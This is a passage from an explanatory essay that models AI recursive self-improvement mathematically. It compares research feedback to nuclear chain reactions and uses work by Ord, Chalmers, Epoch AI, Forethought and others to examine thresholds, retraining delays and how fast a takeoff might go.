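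The economist Michael Kremer offered a reason why the curve had fitted so well for so long. In work from 1993 that Ord summarises, he looked at roughly a million years of history and found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which again means a p of about 2. He modelled this as a loop in which more people have more ideas, and better technology can support more people. In Jones's equation, this makes E rise with A, just as E = C·A does for AI, with people in place of copies of a program.

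That loop suggests that the 1960 forecast failed because better technology stopped bringing proportionally more people, so E no longer followed A. Technology did not hit a ceiling in the 1960s, and ideas need not have suddenly become harder to find. The link between E and A can break for AI as well, since E = C·A assumes that a developer puts every gain in efficiency back into research. If a company moved computing from research to paying customers as its systems improved, research effort would rise more slowly than A. Li and colleagues show that diverting effort like this shifts the threshold for a blowup.

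## How the two thresholds are related

Both k and r are ratios of an effect to its cause, but k counts events and r counts doublings. At k = 1.1, 100 events lead to 110 more. At r = 1.1, one doubling of research effort eventually leads to 1.1 doublings of software efficiency, a 2.14-fold rise. If AI does all the research with a fixed amount of computing power, research effort also rises by 1.1 doublings, which lead to another 1.21 doublings of efficiency.

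An increase from 1,000 to 2,000 is one doubling, just like an increase from 1 to 2, but it adds a thousand times as much. Research can therefore add more to A each month than the month before even if it passes on only half of each doubling, which sounds like a chain reaction dying out.

Economists call a ratio of percentage changes an *elasticity*. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw AI research as a diagram in which each link has an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along each loop, add up the loops and compare the total with 1. The simple software model has two loops. Past progress changes how hard the next improvement is to find, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and it raises research effort, with an elasticity of λ. The total, 1 − β + λ, is the growth exponent p, which exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

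Cunningham and colleagues then multiply r by two more elasticities: how much research effort rises when AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets when its algorithms get more efficient. The simple model sets both to 1. If a 1% gain in capability raised research effort by only 0.6%, an r of 1.5 would give a product of 0.9, and progress would slow down.

### Growing computing acts like a neutron source

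A pile with k below 1 amplifies a steady neutron source by a factor of 1/(1 − k). Jones's equation gives the same formula if a source of growth replaces the neutron source.

In Jones's equation, software settles into growing r times as fast as research effort. Suppose a developer's computing grows at a steady rate n. If better software did nothing for research, effort would grow at n too, and software at r·n. If AI does the research, effort is C·A, and its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of computing and software. Call the growth rate of software g. Then

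g = r·(n + g)

and, as long as r is below 1,

g = r·n/(1 − r)

The feedback multiplies software growth by 1/(1 − r). Research effort grows at n + g, or n/(1 − r). This is the pile's formula with n in place of the source and r in place of k.

If computing doubles once a year and r is 0.5, software without feedback doubles every two years, or half a doubling a year. With feedback, that growth adds to research effort and causes another quarter of a doubling a year, which causes an eighth, and so on, for a total of one doubling a year. At r = 0.9, the series is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ..., which adds up to nine doublings a year, or about one every six weeks.

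Those are steady rates, and software may take a long time to reach them. According to Jones's equation, the growth rate g itself changes in percentage terms at λ times the growth rate of effort minus β times the growth rate of A:

dg/dt = g·[λ·(n + g) − β·g] = g·[λ·n − (β − λ)·g]

The bracket is zero when g = r·n/(1 − r). In the table, λ is 0.5, computing doubles every year, and software is growing at r·n when AI takes over the research.

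| r | Doublings of software a year without feedback | With feedback, in the end | Time until growth is within 10% of that | Gain in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.3 years | 25-fold |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | 9.5 years | 180,000-fold |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 12.7 years | 150 quadrillion-fold |

The doubled growth at r = 0.5 is achievable. The tenfold amplification at r = 0.9 probably isn't, because software would have to improve 150 quadrillion-fold first, and some limit would surely prevent that. Progress still accelerates for more than a decade on the way there, though. After five years software is doubling about 3.5 times a year, up from 0.9. An observer might conclude from this acceleration that r was above 1, when growth in computing had caused it and r had stayed below 1.

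At k = 1, the neutron population in a pile with a steady source grows linearly. Growth is faster in the research model at r = 1, where λ and β are equal. The bracket is then just λ·n, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Software therefore grows faster than exponentially but does not reach infinity at a finite date.

The formula also takes n as given. If better AI brings in more revenue and the developer spends it on chips, n depends on A. Cunningham and colleagues, following the general theory of Davidson and colleagues, add the strength of such economic loops to that of the software loop. For example, a software loop of 0.7 and economic loops of 0.4 add up to 1.1, which is enough for growth to keep accelerating. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion from software alone, but not from software and chips together.

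### Neutrons get used up, but ideas stay

If computing is fixed, n is 0 and the formula gives a steady growth rate of 0. This does not mean that progress ends, as a chain reaction does in a pile with k below 1 and no source. If 100 neutrons enter such a pile with a k of 0.5, the chain includes about 200 neutrons in all and then stops.

When r = 0.5, A grows without limit, but its growth rate approaches zero. Suppose λ = 0.5, β = 1, and the first doubling of A takes a year. After 100 years, A is 1,800 times its starting level and still growing at about 2% a year, down from 83% a year at the start.

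A neutron disappears when it splits an atom, whereas an AI researcher who finds an improvement can keep working, and the improvement remains available. If neutrons survived and each produced half a new neutron per round on average, a hundred would become 150, then 225. The pile would grow at any k above 0. Because ideas persist, research keeps progressing even when r is well below 1. The threshold at r = 1 separates rising growth rates from falling ones.

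When r is below 1, the extra progress from a single boost does die out. Suppose a developer doubles its computing once and keeps the new chips. With r = 0.5, software ends up 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or one doubling, ahead of where it would otherwise have been. With r = 0.9, it ends up nine doublings ahead. These extra doublings behave like a chain of neutrons with k equal to r, but they add to progress that would have continued anyway.

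### Two meanings of "fizzle"

People use the word "fizzle" for outcomes below either threshold. Yudkowsky uses it for a process that nearly halts. His "intelligence fizzle" is a world in which the return on cognitive work is only the logarithm of that work. An AI invests work w and gets back log(w), then reinvests that and gets log(w + log(w)). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first three successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. In the world he describes, millions of copies of a genius accomplish only a little more than one copy would, and life continues mostly as before for centuries.

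Even here, the halt depends on the AI working only once. If it put in 1,000 units every month, and the return were the natural logarithm of all its work so far, the return would be 9.4 after a year and 16.3 after a thousand years. It would grow very slowly, but without limit.

Epoch AI calls any r below 1 a fizzle, because progress then slows down in percentage terms. Cunningham and colleagues likewise describe everything slower than exponential as "fizzling out". These definitions include some very fast growth. With p = 0.9 and a first doubling that takes a year, A rises 220-fold in ten years and 97,000-fold in thirty. An exponential with the same first doubling would rise 1,024-fold and about a billion-fold, so the slower growth counts as a fizzle in Epoch AI's sense, though people living through it would not call it one.

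Diminishing returns of the kind in Jones's equation never bring A to a halt by themselves. Ord calls this a by-product of the power law and notes that more flexible equations can easily produce a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give two mechanisms that would:

- Some improvements have a natural limit. If the code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of their maximum speed, it can improve only twofold.
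- AI may be able to speed up only part of the work. Suppose training needs two processes with equal computing costs, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Even if that process became free, the total cost would only halve.

Either mechanism can cut short a loop that starts above its threshold, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". A forecast that AI progress will fizzle should therefore include the reason. If ideas get harder to find, growth slows in percentage terms over a long period, while a bottleneck or a physical limit sets a level that progress won't pass.

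### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with explicit premises. He uses δ for the difference in intelligence between the first AI that surpasses all humans and its creator. He argues that each AI in the series will create another at least δ more intelligent than itself, until one is as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His crucial assumption, which he calls the *proportionality thesis*, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In a 2012 reply to his critics, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers stated it more precisely, saying that a gain of δ in the designer yields a gain of δ in the systems it can design.

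On this wording, each gain causes one equal gain, so the multiplier is exactly 1. The effect on the score depends on whether δ is a number of points or a percentage. The example system starts with a score of 100, so a first gain of 10 points is the same as a first gain of 10%. The table gives its score after 50 generations if each gain is 0.9, 1 or 1.1 times the one before.

| Each gain, compared with the last | Gains in points | Gains in per cent |
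|---|---|---|
| 0.9 times as large | 199, near a ceiling of 200 | 264, near a ceiling of 265 |
| Equally large | 600 | 11,739 |
| 1.1 times as large | 11,739 | about 10^22 |

With equal gains, the score grows linearly from one generation to the next if δ is in points and exponentially if it is a percentage. The figure 11,739 appears twice because both times it comes from the series 100, 110, 121, 133.1 and so on. Every gain in that series is 10%, so the multiplier is exactly 1 when gains are measured in percentages, but in points each gain is 1.1 times the one before, which puts the multiplier above the threshold. Two people could therefore agree about every machine in the series and still disagree about whether the process was critical or supercritical, because they measured the gains differently.

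Chalmers first treats δ as a difference and later allows it to be a ratio. He suggests a target of a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. The series reaches that target in 49 generations with gains of 10%, but needs 990 with gains of 10 points. Chalmers would be content for the thesis to hold over about 100 steps, so in this example his argument reaches its conclusion only if δ is a ratio.

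The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because every step must be at least δ. This answers the formal objection, but it leaves the argument dependent on the proportionality thesis, as Chalmers acknowledges. He thinks the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on that thesis, and he found it mildly disappointing that none of the commentaries on his article concentrated on it. In his own example of how the thesis might fail, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The whole infinite series compounds to a gain of about 21%.

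Chalmers also repeats a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, so a "teaching explosion" should follow. Chalmers doubts it, partly because a teacher who is 10% better than another need not produce pupils who are 10% better. Teaching has gone on for centuries, and most people would put its multiplier well below 1. Chalmers notes that a defender could argue that AI design is different, but that argument needs evidence about design, which the thesis itself doesn't provide.

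### What survives a change of scale

Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The growth equation shows which conclusions depend on the choice of measure.

If B is the square of A, each doubling of A is two doublings of B, so an r of 0.8 measured in A becomes 1.6 measured in B. The research has not changed, and the loop still has a strength of 0.8, because effort rises only as the square root of B, which halves the 1.6. The threshold at r = 1 applies only if A measures the amount of research labour that the software supplies. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates. Its computer vision data measure training efficiency, and its data on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) measure how much experience a system needs, so an r above 1 in either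 field need not imply an explosion.

Squaring A also lowers the exponent p from 1.39 to about 1.2, but p stays above 1 and the solution still becomes infinite on the same date.

Logarithms do more damage. If B = log(A), the growth equation becomes

dB/dt = c·e^((p−1)·B)

When p = 1, the right-hand side is constant, so B grows linearly while A grows exponentially, as with chess ratings. Faster-than-exponential growth in A can also look ordinary in B.

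| Growth in A | Growth in log A | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| Square of time | Ever slower | On neither scale |
| Exponential | Linear | On neither scale |
| 10% a month, then 20%, then 30% and so on | Roughly the square of time | On neither scale |
| Exponential growth in the growth rate itself | Exponential | On neither scale |
| Hyperbolic | Slow at first, then vertical | On both, at the same date |

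The row with 10%, 20% and 30% is Ord's example of growth that accelerates without ever becoming infinite. It is faster than exponential in A but slower than exponential in log A, so whether growth counts as faster than exponential depends on the scale. Whether growth becomes infinite in finite time depends less on the scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if unlimited growth in one always means unlimited growth in the other, and he shows that if one of them becomes infinite in finite time, so does the other.

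The result fails when one of the measures has a maximum, as the success rate does in Ord's example of the average time between mistakes. Suppose a system makes a mistake in 1% of its working hours, and this share falls linearly to zero over ten months. The average time between mistakes is 100 hours at the start, 200 after five months, 1,000 after nine and infinite after ten. This is a hyperbola with p = 2, even though the error rate falls at a constant pace.

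Ord compares this to a black hole. The equations that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 had an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the choice of coordinates.

The *time horizon*, a widely used measure of AI progress from the evaluation organisation METR, is similar in some respects. It is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in METR's benchmark. The system might still be unable to learn on the job or from a few examples, and other systems might solve much harder problems with less computing. He also doubts that growth in the time horizon would drive the feedback loop, since it describes how long a system can work rather than how fast.

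The efficiency measure A, which most of the models use, may be similarly narrow. Ord suspects that even with unlimited computing, current methods would not succeed where nobody has a clear way to score the output. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow kind. Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to them, and on whether that share falls as efficiency rises.

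Suppose the loops for efficiency add up to 1.2, so that efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date, and a 1% gain in efficiency at first raises broad capability by 1%. If that response shrinks by 0.3% for every further 1% of efficiency, the total for broad capability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The growth rate of broad capability then falls as efficiency goes to infinity, and broad capability ends at 28 times its starting level. If the response shrinks by only 0.1%, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises, but broad capability is still finite when efficiency becomes infinite, at about 22,000 times its starting level.

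## The time each round of improvement takes

Every equation in the last two sections whose solution reaches infinity assumes that a better AI speeds up research as soon as it exists. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a system, test the result and put it to work before the next round can build on it. The growth equation dA/dt = c·A^p has no term for the length of that round, the generation time T. A nuclear pile does have a generation time, but it cannot be calculated from *k* alone. *Why AI may not foom* objects to the pile as a model of AI because it offers little insight into the time scale of self-improvement.

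### Rounds of two years, one year, six months

In Solomonoff's example, as Ord tells it, AI researchers repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, the next 6 months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after 4 years. The multiplication factor is 2 in every round, and the speed becomes infinite only because the rounds get shorter. If every round took 2 years, the same factor would make the computers 4 times as fast after 4 years and about 1,000 times as fast after 20.

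Ord's series simplifies the model in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which uses continuous equations. In the model, computing power per dollar doubles every four years as long as the research community stays at its original size. A developer spends a fixed sum each year on machines that do the same research. Once the machines double the size of the community, the doubling time falls to two years, and the same yearly sum buys more and more researchers. If the yearly sum would buy, at the starting price, as many artificial researchers as there are human ones, the community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

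Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had broken down. He suspected the error was in assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had been true only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He still thought the research community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within 11 years. Ord adds that manufacturers need time to bring out each new generation of chips, especially when it requires a new production method.

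### Rounds of fixed length never reach infinity

Suppose each round takes three months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3.3 million and 10.7 trillion in the first year and a half. After ten rounds it has 209 digits, but it is still finite, as it is on every later date. With time counted in rounds and the same starting value, the continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one round, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

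A blowup is impossible here, as in a chain with a constant k, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Ord shows that this holds however large the gains are. If each round added e^A to A, A would grow as a tower of exponentials with one more level each round, but it would still be finite at the end of every round.

A shrinking doubling time is therefore weaker evidence of a blowup than it looks. In the A + A² example, A doubles once in the first three-month round and 346 times in the tenth, so the average doubling time falls from three months to about six hours. No blowup comes, because each round still takes three months, but someone who extrapolated the fall in doubling time might expect one within weeks.

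### How fast rounds must shrink

Even if each round takes less time than the last, knowledge does not always become infinite at a finite date. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec models computers that produce all new knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. If their speed is proportional to the knowledge so far, knowledge grows exponentially. If their speed is proportional to the square of that knowledge, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, which Moravec had not expected.

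Suppose the first round takes a year and the length of each round depends only on the machines' speed.

| Speed of the n-th generation, compared with the first | Rounds take, in years | 100 rounds take | A million rounds take | Infinitely many rounds take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 100 years | a million years | forever |
| n times | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | 5.2 years | 14.4 years | forever |
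| n² times | 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … | 19.6 months | 19.7 months | 19.7 months |
| Doubles every generation | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |

When the n-th generation is n times as fast, the length of each round shrinks toward zero, but the total time still grows without limit. The boundary between a finite and an infinite total lies at speeds a little above n·log(n).

Ord turns this into a theorem that a loop reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the lengths of its rounds add up to a finite time and A passes every finite level as the rounds go on. Without a finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and if A has a bound, even infinitely many rounds cannot take it past that bound. Ord calls the condition on round lengths the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about crossing infinitely many ever-shorter distances.

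The gain per round hardly matters for this. It can stay constant, or even shrink, provided that the gains still add up to infinity. Ord compares two loops to show how lopsided the theorem is:

- One multiplies A by 2^A in every round, and its n-th round takes 1/n of a year. It never reaches infinity.
- The other adds only 1/n to A in the n-th round, but that round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year. It does reach infinity.

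With a starting level of 1, however, the loop that never reaches infinity has raised A to a 620-digit number after two years and a month. The loop that does reach infinity takes about a century to get there, and a year before then its A is only about 460. So the theorem classifies loops by their eventual behavior, and the loop that never blows up may be far ahead on any date before the other does.

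### Faster than exponential without a blowup

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for growth between exponential and infinite. He found dx/dt = x·(1 + log x), which he described as a "vastly fast double exponential, but without a singularity". Let L = 1 + log x. Then dL/dt = (dx/dt)/x = L, so L grows exponentially and x grows as the exponential of an exponential. Ord's dA/dt = A·log(A) works the same way. The quantity in the table at the start, which went from 1 to 2, 8 and 128 in three years, follows Moravec's equation with logarithms to base 2.

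Squaring the factor (1 + log x) makes growth reach infinity in finite time again. Multiplying the factor by a log-of-a-log term instead gives triple-exponential growth, which is finite at any given time.

In continuous equations, only a narrow range of rules makes A grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in finite time. When every round takes the same time, any rule whose gains rise more than in proportion to A does this. For example, if each round replaces A with A + A², A is nearly squared, so log A roughly doubles every round and A grows as a double exponential, as in Moravec's equation. Ord therefore thinks such growth should be the default expectation for AI that improves AI.

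### With a fixed delay, r multiplies the logarithm

A developer doesn't usually wait for one round to finish before looking for the next improvement, which Ord's stepwise rule leaves out. Li and colleagues allow discoveries to arrive continuously, but let each one raise the research effort only after a deployment delay D. The difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the current level. With the constant c = δ·C^λ from the software model, this gives

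dA/dt = c·A(t−D)^λ·A(t)^(1−β)

When D is 0, this is the equation that reaches infinity for any r above 1. For any fixed D above 0, however short, Li and colleagues prove that it never does. The growth that replaces the blowup follows in three steps:

1. Let B = A^β. Then dB/dt = β·c·A(t−D)^λ = β·c·B(t−D)^r, because λ = r·β.
2. Over one delay, B therefore gains roughly a constant times B(t)^r. If r is above 1 and B is large, this gain dwarfs B(t), so log B(t+D) ≈ r·log B(t) + a constant.
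3. The constant matters less and less as B grows, and log B is β·log A, so every delay multiplies log A by about r. After a time t, log A has grown in proportion to r^(t/D), and log log A ≈ t·log(r)/D.

A chain reaction follows N(t) = N0·k^(t/T). In the long run, the delayed software loop follows the same formula, with log A in place of N, r in place of k and the delay D in place of T. So r acts as a multiplication factor for log A, which grows exponentially if r is above 1 and more slowly otherwise. At r = 1.1, log A doubles every 7.3 delays, just as a chain reaction with k = 1.1 doubles every 7.3 rounds.

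With r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, log A doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. If A has already doubled 10 times, it will have doubled 20 times after 6.4 months, 40 times after 12.8 and 80 times after 19.2. At r = 1, A itself grows exponentially, but more slowly than it would without the delay. For example, if β is 1, a three-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 4.5 months to 6.3.

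The delay makes a large difference to the 19-month example. Suppose the AI that takes over the research had been at the same level for the previous three months, and every later improvement takes three months to deploy. At month 19, when A becomes infinite in the model without a delay, A is only about 12 times its starting level, compared with 19 times under steady doubling every 4.5 months. The delayed loop overtakes steady doubling around month 27. By month 36 it has raised A about 1,200-fold, compared with 256-fold under steady doubling.

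The proof assumes that all the feedback passes through the delay. Li and colleagues say that it does not cover a system with an additional, instantaneous channel. They also treat the delay D as fixed, and Ord shows that a blowup is still possible if the delay shrinks to zero fast enough.

### A one-month floor in the 19-month example

In the 19-month example, the sixth doubling takes 1.2 months and the seventh 0.9. If each doubling needs a new training run, and the developer cannot shorten a run to less than a month, the first six doublings are unaffected and end a little after month 15, with A at 64 times its starting level. After that A doubles once a month.

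| Growth in A | No floor | One-month floor | Steady doubling every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-fold | month 15 | month 15 | month 27 |
| 1,024-fold | month 18 | month 19 | month 45 |
| About a million-fold | month 19 | month 29 | month 90 |
| About a billion-fold | month 19 | month 39 | month 135 |

The floor makes A's growth exponential again instead of hyperbolic, but A still grows 4,096-fold a year, compared with about 6-fold at the starting pace. The floor delays the first thousandfold gain by only about six weeks.

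With a floor of one day per round, the loop would get through 19 doublings before it hit the limit, and it would reach a billion-fold improvement only about a week later than without a floor. Ord's theorem rules out infinite growth in finite time for any floor, however short. For a forecaster, the length of the floor matters much more than whether there is one.

The example also assumes that a round never yields more than one doubling. According to Ord, once rounds stop getting shorter, growth becomes linear if each round adds a fixed amount and exponential if each adds a fixed percentage. The last doubling before the floor took A from 32 to 64. If each later month also added 32, A would be at 352 nine months later, whereas a doubling every month would take it to about 33,000. If the percentage gains kept increasing from round to round, as in the delayed equation with r above 1, growth would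 stay faster than exponential. With r = 1.386 and a delay of one month, log A would double about every two months.

Ord finds the fixed percentage quite plausible. In the explosion he sketches, growth is at first exponential at human speed, then accelerates while AI shortens the rounds, and becomes a much steeper exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter. The steeper growth lasts until A nears its ceiling. Observers would see faster-than-exponential growth only in the middle phase, and a hyperbola might fit that phase well.

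### Seconds for a scaffold, years for a factory

AI developers have many feedback loops, with very different generation times. Ord estimates that it takes seconds to redesign a *scaffold* (the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory), months to design better pretraining (a model's long initial training), and decades to design a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months and that fine-tuning, or adjusting an existing model, takes much less. New chip technology takes many months to reach factories and turn into a stock of chips, and new factories take years to build.

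If the shortest loop set the pace, rounds could take a few seconds, and any floor on their length would be irrelevant. Ord doubts that the shortest loop sets the pace, because such loops involve only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold might find some improvements, but he thinks it would soon run out of them if the underlying model stayed the same.

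The pace of acceleration can depend on a long loop rather than on the average length of the loops. Suppose each doubling of A leads to another half a doubling within days, through scaffolds and fine-tuning, and to 0.7 of a doubling three months later, through the next pretraining run. The short loops alone are below the threshold, so they turn one doubling from a pretraining run into only two (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). Those two doublings lead to 1.4 more through the next run, which the short loops raise to 2.8. The gain grows 1.4-fold per run, so growth is faster than exponential, but each step of the acceleration takes three months because it requires another pretraining run.

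If each doubling led to 1.1 further doublings through the short loops alone, those loops could sustain growth without pretraining, and the generation time would be days. So in this simple picture, the fastest loops whose strengths add up to more than 1 determine the generation time. Slower loops add to the growth without delaying it.

The strengths of the feedback loops may not stay constant. Forethought expects developers to use the loops with the shortest lags first and turn to slower ones as those run out. The generation time could then get longer during an explosion, when the models that reach infinity require it to get shorter. Forethought also expects developers to shorten the lags themselves, for instance by building chip factories faster. Whether the rounds get shorter therefore depends on whether developers shorten the lags before they have to turn to slower loops, and neither Ord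 nor Forethought has measurements that would settle this.

### Does retraining block acceleration?

The three-month training run is the most obvious candidate for a minimum time per round, and it might stop progress from continuing to accelerate if every new generation needs one. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, answers that developers can use some of their progress to shorten the runs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can train a better model with the same amount of computing, or an equally good model with half as much, in half the time.

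The note starts from a median guess that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Doubling the pace of the whole cycle also requires halving the training time, which takes a sixth software doubling, so the pace doubles about every six doublings.

Retraining lowers the growth exponent p from 1.2 to about 1.17. Each doubling then takes 89% as long as the one before instead of 87%, and the time to infinity rises from 7.7 to 9.2 times the length of the first doubling, close to the note's figure of about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if acceleration would otherwise be extreme. If the pace doubled with every doubling of software without retraining, it would take two doublings of software to double the pace with retraining. In that case, p would fall from 2 to 1.5, and the time to infinity would be about 70% longer.

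This reply satisfies Ord's Zeno condition only if training runs can keep halving every six doublings, so that their total time is finite. Forethought assumes that developers can spread the training over enough chips working in parallel, and warns that retraining could slow things down much more if they can't. Ord, discussing a similar case from Eth and Davidson, expects training times to stop shrinking at some hard limit. On Forethought's schedule, a three-month run shrinks to a day after about 39 doublings, a 500-billion-fold gain, which is about as much as Forethought thinks software can improve before it reaches physical limits. An explosion on that schedule might therefore reach those limits before its training runs got shorter than a day. If runs couldn't get shorter than a month, they would stop shrinking after fewer than ten doublings.

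The 20% figure also depends on the assumption that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Forethought's spreadsheet model covers a more abrupt case. AI takes over all the research when training still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as it was when the note appeared. Half the computing power goes to searching for better algorithms and the other half to repeatedly retraining the AI. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

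| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining roughly triples the time when the first run lasts 100 days and doubles it when the run lasts 30. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless runs have already become much shorter or the developer gets large gains without retraining, from fine-tuning or from running models more efficiently. The spreadsheet leaves those gains out, so it may overstate the delay. If AI took over research gradually, developers would also have time to shorten their runs in advance, which would bring the delay closer to 20%.

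Because generation times matter so much, Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their current ones, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

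## What each threshold says about speed

People who ask whether AI will go critical usually want to know whether progress will become too fast to handle, but they can't learn that from either threshold. GovAI's speed definition of an intelligence explosion, years of AI progress in months or less, is a usable test. A feedback loop can stay above either threshold for years without meeting that definition, and a loop below the threshold can meet it almost at once.

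Suppose human researchers find improvements at a steady rate, and each improvement leads AI systems to find 0.9 more a day later, a multiplication factor of 0.9. This loop is subcritical, so its pace can never exceed ten times the human pace, but it reaches nine times that pace after 22 days. At another laboratory, the factor is 1.1 and the delay is three months. That loop is supercritical and will eventually overtake the first, but it needs about two years to reach ten times the human pace.

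### One starting pace, with and without a head start

For the growth exponent, suppose A is growing at a rate of 0.154 a month when AI takes over the research. If that rate stayed constant, A would double every 4.5 months and grow 6.3-fold a year. GovAI took the 4.5-month doubling time from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which compared the capabilities of leading models with the compute used to train them. It found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

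With f for the initial speed-up, the growth equation has the solution

A(t)/A0 = [1 − (p−1)·f·g0·t]^(−1/(p−1))

After 12 months g0·t is 0.154 × 12 = 1.848, so the first year brings:

- with p = 1.01 and no speed-up, (1 − 0.01 × 1.848)^(−100), or 6.5-fold growth
- with p = 1.39 and no speed-up, (1 − 0.39 × 1.848)^(−2.56), or 26-fold growth
- with p = 0.9 and a tenfold speed-up, (1 + 0.1 × 18.48)^10, or about 35,000-fold growth

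The table adds some other combinations. Its fourth column converts the growth into years of software progress at the old pace.

| Growth exponent p | Initial speed-up | Growth in A in the first year | Years of progress at the old pace | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | 5.5-fold | 0.9 | never |
| 1 | none | 6.3-fold | 1 | never |
| 1.01 | none | 6.5-fold | 1 | 54 years |
| 1.39 | none | 26-fold | 1.8 | 16.7 months |
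| 0.5 | tenfold | 105-fold | 2.5 | never |
| 0.9 | tenfold | 35,000-fold | 5.7 | never |
| 1 | tenfold | 107 million-fold | 10 | never |
| 1.39 | tenfold | no finite value | no finite value | 7 weeks |

The loop with p = 1.01 is above the threshold, but after one year it is less than 2% ahead of a plain exponential. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts a simulated future as an explosion whenever the relevant returns exceed 1, however slightly, so an explosion by its definition could go unnoticed for a long time. Its central estimate of the returns on efficiency is 1.07. If β is 1, then p is also 1.07, which gives 7.2-fold growth in the first year and a blowup after 7.7 years.

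Li and colleagues calculate how long it might be until the blowup when r is uncertain. Their illustrative distribution for r matches one published estimate, with a 90% range of about 0.73 to 2.09, and gives a 74% probability that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite because the wait grows without limit as r approaches 1 from above.

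The growth rate of the loop with p = 0.9 and a tenfold speed-up falls from the first day. After a year it is 3.5 times the rate before the takeover, and after nearly five years it is back to the old rate, with A up ten billion-fold. The growth rate of the loop with p = 1.39 rises, reaching 3.6 times its starting value after a year. The two loops are then growing at almost the same rate, but A is 1,300 times larger in the subcritical loop. The other loop catches up only after more than 16 months, about four days before its blowup date.

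### Five numbers that set the pace

The starting growth rate, the initial speed-up, the exponent, the floor on round time and the distance to the limits of software all affect how fast a takeoff goes:

- The starting growth rate stretches or shrinks the whole calendar. If A doubled every 3 months instead of every 4.5, the blowup at p = 1.39 would come after 11 months.
- The initial speed-up does the same from the moment of takeover. A tenfold jump gives at once a pace that the loop with p = 1.39 takes 15 months to reach.
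- The exponent sets how the pace changes as A rises. With each tenfold gain in A, the growth rate is multiplied by 2.5 if p is 1.39, by 1.02 if p is 1.01 and by 0.79 if p is 0.9.
- A floor on round time caps the pace. If A could double at most once a month, the loop with p = 0.9 and the tenfold speed-up would grow 4,096-fold in its first year instead of 35,000-fold. The loop with p = 1.39 wouldn't notice the floor that year, because its doublings still take longer than a month.
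- The distance to the limits caps the total gain. If software could improve only a thousandfold, the loop with p = 0.9 could use that up in six and a half months.

Even the starting rate can change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the speedup beginning in April 2024. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The index reflects growth in computing as well as better software, so it doesn't translate directly into a new value for g0, but a forecaster's starting figure based on the pace in 2023 would soon have been out of date.

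### Forethought's model

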